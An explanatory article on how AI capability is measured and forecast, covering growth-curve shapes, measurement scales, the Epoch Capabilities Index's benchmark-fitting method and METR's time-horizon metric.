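# The shape of AI capability curves, and what general scores say about solving hard problems

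## What is a capability curve, and what about it is unknown?

A capability curve is a graph of how capable AI models are against their release date or the amount of computation used to train them. Each point is one model. Forecasters draw a line through the points and extend it to try to predict what later models will be able to do, and when.

Forecasting what future models can do from a capability curve takes two steps, and both are uncertain. The forecaster has to know the curve's shape, but a straight line, an exponential and an S-curve can all pass close to the same few points before they diverge. The forecaster also has to know what a given score means in practice, such as which problems no current model can solve would be solved by a model that scores a certain number of points above today's best.

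### The two axes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. WinoGrande, for example, consists of short questions about everyday sentences, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, though o3 is the better model. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate weaker models. OpenAI's early GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was far more capable.

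A curve that covers several years therefore needs a general score, meaning a single number that summarises a model's capability across many tasks. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score fitted to results on dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. These three scores, plotted by date, make a small capability curve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a different general score called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

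The horizontal axis can show either the date of release or the computation used in training. A modern training method gets more out of the same number of arithmetic operations than an old one did. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for such improvements in algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates it by multiplying the training compute by the gain in efficiency. If a new method reaches an old level of capability with a quarter of the compute, then a run of 10^25 operations with the new method counts as 4 × 10^25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines the same quantity as the raw computation that a developer would have needed without any algorithmic innovation.

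The gain in efficiency is very hard to estimate. Epoch AI collected estimates ranging from about 1.1 times a year to 300 times a year. The post's best guess is around 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Over three years, the two ends of that interval compound to 8 times and 125,000 times. The gain also varies with the amount of compute. In an experiment that the post describes, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer (the design behind current language models) with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. So a model's position along the effective-compute axis can be about as debatable as its height.

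### From ability to a chance of success

Suppose that every model has an ability and every problem a difficulty, both of them numbers on one scale. The logistic success curve turns the gap between the two into a probability of success:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 88% of the time if its ability is two units above the difficulty, and 27% of the time if its ability is one unit below. Psychometricians use this kind of formula for people and exam questions, and chess ratings are based on nearly the same one.

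The formula looks simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A chance of 88% is odds of about 7.4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is exactly ability minus difficulty:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

One more unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds of success on any problem by 2.718, but the gain in percentage points depends on how close the model's ability is to the problem's difficulty. Moving from one unit below the difficulty to level with it raises the chance of success from 27% to 50%. Moving from five units below to four raises it only from 0.7% to 1.8%, and moving from four units above to five raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Because the curve flattens at the top, scores barely rise even as models keep improving, which is known as saturation.

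The shape of the curve is an assumption. Statisticians call any formula that connects ability minus difficulty with the observed score a link function, and they usually choose the logistic curve, largely by convention. Other S-shaped curves nearly match it in the middle but differ in the far tails, where very hard problems lie.

### What the numbers on an axis can mean

Whether a curve is straight or bent depends on what its vertical units mean, a problem psychologists met long before AI researchers did. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. An ordinal scale gives only the order. His example is the hardness of minerals, where any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. On an interval scale, a unit means the same amount everywhere. Degrees Celsius are an example,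 so going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. But the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. "Twice" makes sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, like length, duration or temperature in kelvins.

The same exam marks can form a ratio scale or an ordinal one. They are a ratio scale when they count right answers, so six is 50% more than four, but only an ordinal scale when they measure how much mathematics a pupil knows. The seventh mark may depend on a much harder question than the fifth, and a pupil who scores zero still knows some mathematics. Stevens also classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he said they try to approximate interval scales. He largely accepted averaging ordinal numbers, since the practice often leads to fruitful results. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in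 *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject his typology as a guide to which calculations are legitimate. The distinction still matters for capability curves, because different claims about them require different scales. "GPT-5 is better than GPT-4" requires only an ordinal scale. "Progress sped up in 2024" compares the sizes of steps, so it is meaningless without an interval scale, and "twice as capable" also requires a true zero.

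### The candidate shapes

In the formulas below, C is capability and t is time (or the logarithm of effective compute, which forecasters often use instead). The simplest shape is linear growth, C = a + bt, which adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth, C = a·e^(kt), adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant.

An S-curve starts out looking exponential, passes its steepest point at some date m, and levels off at a ceiling L:

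C = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The S-curve is the same mathematical function as the logistic success curve, but it relates time to capability, while the success curve relates ability to the chance of solving a problem. Either could hold without the other. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) explains that S-curves arise in biology because members of a population reproduce less successfully as it gets denser, until growth stops. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes fit the formula reasonably well. Technologies can be messier. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the airspeed record as three or four S-curves in a row. Each generation of engine reached its limit and a better one replaced it, until the record reached about 3,500 km/h, where it still stands.

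Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps getting shorter. One example is C = a·e^(kt²), where t is the time since some starting date. This curve eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every date.

Some superexponential curves are more violent than that and reach infinity on a particular date T:

C = K / (T − t)^q

With q = 1, each doubling takes half the time remaining before T. A quantity that has just doubled in four years doubles again in two, then in one, then in six months, and so doubles infinitely many times before T. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The fit was typically off by only about 7%, with q at 0.99 and T late in 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe the prediction and used the equation to make a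 point about population control. *End of the world in 2026?*, a later replotting with newer data, shows the real population leaving the curve around 2000. Although the formula fit nearly two thousand years of data well, its figure for 2020, just 62 years after the data ended, was about 27 billion people, more than three times the actual population of just under 8 billion.

Several of these shapes come from one equation. The philosopher Toby Ord sets the rate of growth proportional to a power of the present level: dC/dt = k·C^p. Growth is linear if p is 0, quadratic if p is one half (faster than linear but slower than exponential), and exponential if p is 1. If p is above 1, C reaches infinity at a finite date. (Von Foerster's population curve corresponds to a p of about 2; his team assumed that people who can communicate make one another more productive.) The equation does not produce the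 S-curve or the milder kind of superexponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that when AI systems help to build better AI systems, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the duration of each feedback cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero.

### How relabelling the axis changes the shape

Suppose three imaginary models, A, B and C, are released a year apart and labelled 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the effect of relabelling the vertical axis while keeping the models in the same order. It also shows the label each version gives a fourth model if the underlying trend continues.

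| Label on the axis | A, year 1 | B, year 2 | C, year 3 | D, year 4 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | straight line |
| 2^x | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | exponential |
| score on a benchmark of difficulty 2 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | S-curve |
| 1/(4 − x) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | infinite | infinity in finite time |

Every row describes the same models. Even in the bottom row, nothing remarkable happens in year 4, when model D is one step better than C. If we know only the order of the models, "AI is on an exponential" and "AI is improving steadily" describe the same facts. Stevens gave a quick test for this: if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values, it is not even an interval scale.

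The labels still matter for forecasts, because people like to extend simple shapes. A forecaster who sees only the second row and fits a straight line to 2, 4 and 8 will predict 10.7 for model D, well short of 16. Real data behave much like the first two rows. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady progress on the ECI was exponential progress on the time horizon.

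This argument doesn't apply to quantities with natural units, such as minutes or numbers of people. An infinite population is physically impossible, however one draws the graph. The ambiguity affects "capability" itself, which has no natural unit, and any claim about capability in general that is inferred from a countable quantity.

### The two unknown relationships

The first unknown is how ability grows with time or compute. Forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost to build, but they do not know how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, why more compute improves models so regularly, or whether it will continue to do so. No growth continues for ever, but knowing this is not enough to predict when it will slow. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of solar power, where official forecasts predicted year after year that installations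 were about to level off, but installations kept growing.

The second unknown is how the chance of solving a very hard problem grows with ability. Ho and colleagues face this question when interpreting their own scale, on which GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. They ask what tasks we should expect future systems to perform if those systems surpass the best current one by twice the gap between those two models, and they regard intuition as a poor guide to the answer.

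The success curve shows why. Two jumps come to about 2.1 units, though this is approximate because the conversion to log-odds differs between benchmarks. If a problem lies 5 units above today's best model, that improvement raises the chance of success from 0.7% to about 5%, and a few dozen attempts would probably solve it. If the problem lies 12 units above, the chance rises from 6 in a million to 50 in a million, which makes no difference for most purposes. A forecaster could know the first relationship perfectly, including the month in which the 2.1 units arrive, and still not know which case applies.

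Giving today's model more attempts at a problem may do little to show how large the gap is. A hundred independent attempts would all fail about 51% of the time at a gap of 5 units and 99.9% of the time at a gap of 12, so a hundred failures are weak evidence for the larger gap over the smaller one. Ho and colleagues find a similar problem in their data. Few models score well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most results lie on the flat bottom of the curve. The difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are very uncertain and, they suspect, somewhat too high. An open problem, one that no person or machine is known to have solved when the attempt begins, is the extreme case because there are no successes to fit.

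## How is a general score for AI models built, and are its units equal?

Researchers compute the Epoch Capabilities Index by finding the model abilities and problem difficulties that would make the observed scores most likely, since they can't measure either directly. The resulting order of models is fairly trustworthy. It is much less certain that ten points mean the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom, because the size of a point depends on the formula Epoch AI chose for turning scores into abilities.

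### From a score to an ability

The formula is the logistic success curve with one addition:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here m is a model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's ability (Epoch AI calls it capability), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function. The new term is α_b, the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores change on either side of 50%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50% whatever the slope. Ho and colleagues connect the slope to how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can do one of them can probably do most of them, so scores rise quickly over a narrow range of ability. Scores rise more slowly on a benchmark that mixes easy tasks with very hard ones.

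Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% and 59%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

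Running the formula in reverse converts scores into differences in ability. If one model scores 25% on ARC-AGI and another scores 72%, their odds of success are 1 to 3 and about 2.6 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are −1.10 and 0.94, a difference of 2.04. Dividing by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives a gap of about 10 ECI points. The same two scores on WeirdML would mean a gap of about 26 points, because WeirdML's slope is shallower and the same difference in scores therefore reflects a bigger difference in ability.

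The calculation is imprecise for benchmark scores near 0% or 100%, because such scores are compatible with a wide range of abilities. On ARC-AGI, a score that rounds to 1% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, a range of more than 5 ECI points, whereas the range from 49.5% to 50.5% covers only 0.2 points.

### Fitting every model and benchmark together

The example assumed that the slope and difficulty were known. In practice, Epoch AI has to estimate them from the same scores it uses to estimate abilities, which is possible only because many models have been tested on several benchmarks.

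In an imaginary case where all slopes are 1, model A has taken only an easy benchmark and model C only a hard one, and each scored 50%. These scores alone are not enough to compare A with C. A third model, B, has taken both benchmarks, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. B is therefore 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units more difficult. Because A and C each scored 50%, their abilities equal the difficulties of the benchmarks they took, so C is 3 units more able than A, though they have never taken the same test. When the benchmarks have more models in common, the slopes can be estimated too. If a group of models score close together on other benchmarks but far apart on a new one, the new one must have a steep slope.

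Real scores never agree this neatly. In the original study, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They started every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a standard least-squares routine to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. No single benchmark determines a model's place. In an early edition of the index, Epoch AI gave the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 133.6 and a contemporary version of Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3. Claude had scored only 9% on a mock mathematics competition, compared with Gemini's 23%, but its results on other benchmarks made up the difference.

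Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope. A model's published ECI is the mean of its range. The fit also allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others, and for scores varying less near 0% or 100%. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where scores are informative about ability.

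According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models released since 2023. Epoch AI first adjusts the scores for guessing and for faulty questions. On a test with four options per question, the 25% expected from guessing becomes zero. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the best possible score there was 57%, and a raw 40% becomes about 70%. If a model has results at several levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses the best. METR's time horizon is now one of the 59 inputs, so agreement between it and the ECI no longer comes from two fully separate measurements.

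Ho and colleagues build their score from results on whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, because question-by-question results don't exist for many benchmarks. They point out that if someone split a benchmark arbitrarily into two halves, the two halves together would count about twice as much as the original, though no question or answer had changed.

Even perfect data would not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Ability and difficulty enter the formula only through their difference, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling all of them and halving every slope also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no error bars, and every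 other model's error bar describes its position relative to them. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

### What Epoch AI means by linear

Epoch AI describes the ECI as "linear", in effect an interval scale, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points. The slope of the ECI trend has no absolute meaning, but Epoch AI interprets a change in the slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

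ECI units are equal by construction in the narrow sense that, within any one benchmark, each point adds the same amount to a model's log-odds of success. Ten points multiply the odds of success on ARC-AGI by about 8, whether the model starts at 130 or 150, but multiply the odds on WeirdML by only about 2.2.

People's impressions don't obviously support the claim that equal gaps in score are equally impressive. When Ho and colleagues extended their data back before 2023, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was about 0.6 of their units and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about 1.0, yet many people had found the second jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues offer two plausible explanations. Many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the improvement in smaller steps, and the data on older models are sparse, so the estimate of the first gap may be wrong. A third possibility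 is that a unit at the lower end of the scale represents a larger gain in what people mean by capability than a unit higher up. The benchmark scores can't rule this out.

### Where the units come from

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, and the comparison also shows what is wrong with the units. The makers of a classical IQ test add up each person's correct answers, rank everyone by the total, and assign scores to the ranks so that the scores form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone ahead of 84% of the population gets 115, and someone ahead of 98% gets 130. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are the same size because the test makers chose a bell curve, not because anyone discovered that they are equal amounts of intelligence.

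In the ECI, the link function determines the spacing of the scale, as the bell curve did above. With the logistic curve, raising a model's score from 0.1% to 1% takes about half as much added ability as raising it from 1% to 50%. With the S-curve derived from the bell curve, which is also a reasonable choice, it takes about a third as much. With a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it takes about a fiftieth as much.

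Ho and colleagues started from the idea that scores rise in proportion to ability until they hit the floor or the ceiling. They adopted the logistic curve because they expected the corners at those limits to be rounded, but they also tried a straight line with sharp corners. In cross-validation, where part of the data is held back to test the fit's predictions, the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%, but the Akaike information criterion slightly favours the logistic curve. So the data give little basis for choosing between the two formulas, even though they imply vastly different step sizes at the bottom of a benchmark.

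The choice of link function has a limited effect, because a model at the bottom of one benchmark is usually in the middle of another, and all the usual link functions are nearly straight in the middle. A different link function would probably preserve the broad picture but change details, such as whether one version upgrade was bigger than another. However, a plausible-looking chart of the ECI is weak evidence that the spacing between scores is right. Across models, the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with its own rank order, so a chart of ranks alone looks much the same.

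Ranks are a bad scale for measuring the speed of progress. The same large improvement raises the top rank by one if a company holds it back for a year and releases it all at once, but by ten if the company releases it in ten instalments. The ECI has a related but less serious weakness, because people design benchmarks around the models available at the time. A benchmark is useless if every model already aces it or if every model will score zero on it for a decade, so researchers aim for the range in between.

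Suppose that models take a year to climb from 10% to 90% on one benchmark, and another year to do the same on its harder successor. Progress was steady if both benchmarks cover equally wide ranges of ability, but the rate of progress halved if the successor covers a range half as wide. The raw scores would be identical in both cases. The ECI fit can distinguish them only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, apart from being shifted and stretched. The fit then depends heavily on models that took both tests, and many of those will score near the top of the old benchmark and near the bottom of the new one, where link functions differ most. Requiring four scores between 10% and 90% reduces this problem but does not remove it.

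Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. They also lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the reasoning models of that period were built to do. These changes in the tests could account for some of the ECI's apparent speed-up in 2024.

School testing has had the same problem for decades. To measure how much children learn from one year to the next, test designers link an easier test for younger pupils to a harder one for older pupils, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks. The same children's learning can appear to speed up or slow down as they go through school, depending on how the tests are linked. This happens even though school tests have far better data, with thousands of pupils answering hundreds of questions.

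Ho and colleagues checked how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping some at random and refitting the rest, a hundred times. The median estimate of the frontier's rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. That is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. But all hundred fits used the logistic curve, so this check couldn't reveal a problem with the curve itself. The published error bars don't account for that possibility either.

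### Equal units or fewer assumptions

Psychometricians have long argued about equal units, and their methods include two extremes. One is the Rasch model, which gives every question's success curve the same slope, so it assumes that all questions separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. One more unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Chess ratings have this property too, since 100 more Elo points multiply a player's odds by about 1.8 against any opponent.

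If Epoch AI could collect benchmarks that all had the same slope, and the Rasch model fitted them, there would be good reason to treat the ECI as an interval scale. But Epoch AI would have to throw out a lot of data, including at least one of ARC-AGI and WeirdML.

Equal units would also be less useful than they sound, because they would only measure success at answering benchmark questions. Similarly, equal units of exam performance are not equal units of how much mathematics a pupil knows. Chess mostly avoids this problem, since being good at chess is very nearly the same as winning chess games. But the relationship between software engineering ability and scores on a software benchmark follows an unknown curve, and even a perfect Rasch scale wouldn't reveal its shape.

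Mokken scaling is at the other extreme. It lets a question's success curve take any shape, as long as the curve never falls as ability rises. This is a much safer assumption, and nearly all the benchmarks could stay. But without a fixed shape, nothing sets the size of a unit, so the result is only a ranking.

| Method | Assumption about the curves | What a gap in ability means |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | same shape and same slope everywhere | the same change in odds on every question |
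| ECI | same shape, but each benchmark has its own slope | the same change in odds within a benchmark, different changes between benchmarks |
| Mokken | each curve only has to keep rising | nothing beyond which model is ahead |

The ECI lies between the Rasch model and Mokken scaling, and partly shares the drawbacks of both. Its slopes let it use far more data than a Rasch model could, but they remove the common unit across questions. Unlike Mokken scaling, it requires all benchmarks to share one S-shape, and real benchmarks do so only roughly. Like both, it measures success on the questions that people happened to put into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also call the idea that a single number captures a model's capabilities "over-simplified", though that is a separate problem from the size of the units.

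### Compute as a ruler

Another way to get equal units is to base the score on a quantity that already has them. Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, and it doesn't depend on the choices of benchmark designers. The proposal is to measure intelligence by the logarithm of effective compute, so that every tenfold increase counts as one equal step.

The score's defenders concede that any rescaling that keeps models in the same order is formally allowed, but they argue that some scales are more informative than others. Scores on individual benchmarks tend to rise along a logistic curve over time, and most take 6 to 24 months to go from near the bottom to near the top. Effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year, so the curves keep their shape when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. Most benchmarks saturate over 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, with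 an average of about one. Plotted against effective compute itself, the curves would be lopsided, and each new benchmark's curve would be many times wider than the last. The defenders consider the logarithm the natural scale because it gives by far the simpler description.

The ECI offers some independent support. Ho and colleagues gave their fit no information about compute, yet the abilities that came out rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Within a family of models trained by the same recipe, they write

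C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the gain in ability per unit of ln F, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. On the ECI scale, a tenfold increase in compute would then be worth somewhere between 7 and 11 points. (The conversion is rough because the current index uses a newer fit.) Each generation supplied only four models, and Ho and colleagues can't explain why the third differs so much from the other two. They also note that the true relationship might not be a straight line.

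The log-compute scale can also be converted very roughly into IQ points. Some modern IQ tests use the same logistic curves as the ECI, and between about 70 and 145 their scores have a nearly linear relationship with scores on classical bell-curve tests. On these tests, people's chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though the span can be 25 points for some questions and more than 70 for others. If AI models need about a tenfold increase in effective compute to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark, then a tenfold increase corresponds to about 50 IQ points. A rough 2026 estimate made this way gives a range of 25 to 100 points.

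If that is right, exponential growth in compute produces only steady growth in intelligence. At 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases. It would take 36 at 25 points and 9 at 100 points. But there are no good statistics on people with IQs above about 145, so an IQ of 1,000 is an extrapolation of a formula, and no existing test could confirm it.

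The exchange rate may be wrong even within the human range. It compares whole benchmarks with single IQ questions. A benchmark mixes questions of different difficulty, so its curve is wider than the curves of its individual questions, and correcting for this would raise the figure above 50. Direct testing suggests a lower figure. On one set of IQ-style questions that is not available online, so that models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training, the best AI models rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026. That is 15 to 20 points a year, or about the same per tenfold increase in effective compute if it grows tenfold a year. Defenders of the higher estimate reply that AI models have very uneven skills, so an average over a whole test understates how fast they improve on any one kind of question. They may be right, but if models' skills are that uneven,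 a human IQ score probably doesn't mean much for them.

The bigger objection is that benchmark designers produce the regularity that the argument starts from. Nobody publishes a benchmark that is already saturated, and designers often mix easy, medium and hard questions so that it will last for a year or two. If they succeed, benchmarks will take about that long to saturate however fast AI is improving. If compute is also growing exponentially, curves with similar widths in years will have similar widths in powers of ten of compute. Defenders reply that the logarithmic description is still the simplest one, which is true but gives it little support, because the objection explains why the description would be simple even if equal ratios of compute did not bring equal gains in ability.

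The widths aren't very similar either. With Epoch AI's slopes, going from 10% to 90% takes about 21 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 55 on WeirdML. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is a little over two tenfold increases for ARC-AGI and about six for WeirdML, which is well outside the range of half to two. Two benchmarks are weak evidence, though, and the conversion is crude.

Effective compute is also hard to measure. Ho and colleagues estimate from the three LLaMA generations that efficiency grows by a factor of anywhere from 1 (no gain) to 50 each year. That range spans about 1.7 powers of ten, more than the whole width of a typical benchmark on the defenders' account. The logarithm of compute is a sensible axis for forecasting, since developers can plan compute years ahead and its relationship with benchmark scores has been fairly regular, but treating each tenfold increase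 as an equal gain in intelligence is still a choice.

Thermometers once had similar problems. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same way, so thermometers that use them can agree at two fixed points but differ slightly in between, and for a long time no one could tell which was right. Physicists eventually developed a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid, byaligning improvements in their instruments and the theory of heat in turn over many years. AI has no equivalent theory yet, and its measures differ by much more than the two thermometers did.

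### Which comparisons survive

The order of models is the feature of the ECI that depends least on the choice of link function. If one model scores well above another, it will rank higher under any reasonable link function. The order is less certain when scores are close. Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and o3 a score of 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals overlap, so o3's lead is likely but not certain.

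Even if the index's units are not equal, we can still tell which of two gaps is larger when they differ greatly in size. In the early edition of the index, GPT-4 was about 15 points below o1, and o1 was about 3 points below o3. To make the second gap larger, a relabelling of the scores would have to stretch the scale between o1 and o3 more than fourfold relative to the scale below o1. That is possible, but nothing in the data suggests it. People make similar judgements about many things that have no proper unit. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is fairly clearly larger, though nobody can say how many times larger.

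Gaps of similar size can't be ranked this way. In the early edition, o3 was about 3 points above o1, and GPT-5 was about 6 points above o3. In the later edition, o3 is 4.4 points above o1, and GPT-5 is only 2.9 points above o3. The order of the two gaps reversed because Epoch AI changed its data and the way it treated different levels of thinking effort, even though the link function stayed the same.

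ECI scores don't support claims about exact proportions, because nobody has established that ECI points are equal units of capability. For example, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, but this doesn't show that their capability is growing 2.3 times as fast.

Predictions of benchmark scores don't need equal units. A model with an ECI of 155 should score about 88% on ARC-AGI, and that prediction would stay the same if Epoch AI stretched or squeezed parts of its scale and redrew the ARC-AGI curve to match. But for a problem far harder than anything in the benchmarks, there are no scores to fit the curve to, so the prediction depends on the link function that Epoch AI assumed.

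## What do time horizons measure, and why do they rise exponentially?

METR fits nearly the same curve as Epoch AI but reports the result in hours. In METR's formula, a model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon, so each equal step in ability multiplies the horizon by the same amount. This is why the ECI looks linear and the time horizon looks exponential for the same models. The formula doesn't settle whether hours or their logarithm better represent progress. For the best models, the estimated hours are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

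### From a stopwatch to a horizon

Most of METR's recent figures come from its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, 2026). Of these, 66 are single steps of software work that take a person seconds. Another 157 come from a collection called HCAST and mostly take a person between a minute and 16 hours. The other five are long machine-learning research problems. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

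METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task's length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The gap is worst among the long tasks, where METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

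Each model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits this formula to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses h and β separately for each model to make the observed results as likely as possible. This is the logistic success curve again, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. METR bases difficulty on human completion time, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

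The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and it determines the horizon at any other success rate. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4:

β(ln h − ln t) = ln 4

Solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

t = h(1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, then (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, and the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is almost the same. A model with a "12-hour horizon" can therefore fail one in five of the tasks that take a person a little over an hour.

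The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that number is close to meaningless. According to a METR note on the method's limitations, written by a co-author of the original paper, measuring a 99% horizon would take an estimated 300 or so highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

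### What the hours refer to

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the model works. When models complete a task, they usually do so much faster than people. At its 50% horizon, a model may pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original suite was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

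The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR has in mind something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Time horizons are based on how long tasks take a person who is new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the code would be faster. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. According to the limitations note, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

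### Why one chart is straight and the other bends upwards

Every model attempts every task in METR's suite, so a model's total score almost determines its fitted ability. The horizon has roughly doubled with each gain of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks passed. The spread of task lengths explains this figure. The tasks range from one second to just under 30 hours, which is between 16 and 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks, and a model that doubled its horizon would pass about another 6% of the suite.

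Models' total scores have risen at a roughly steady rate, so their horizons have risen exponentially. A chart of the logarithm of the horizon looks much like a chart of the ECI, and METR's chart usually has a logarithmic axis for this reason.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from the end of 2025, argues that the exponential is close to a tautology. Its test ignores which tasks each model passed, keeps only the overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, fixes β at 0.7, and still recovers the exponential trend. The critique attributes this to the logistic formula, but a METR researcher replied in the comments that they had tried a different curve and still got an exponential.

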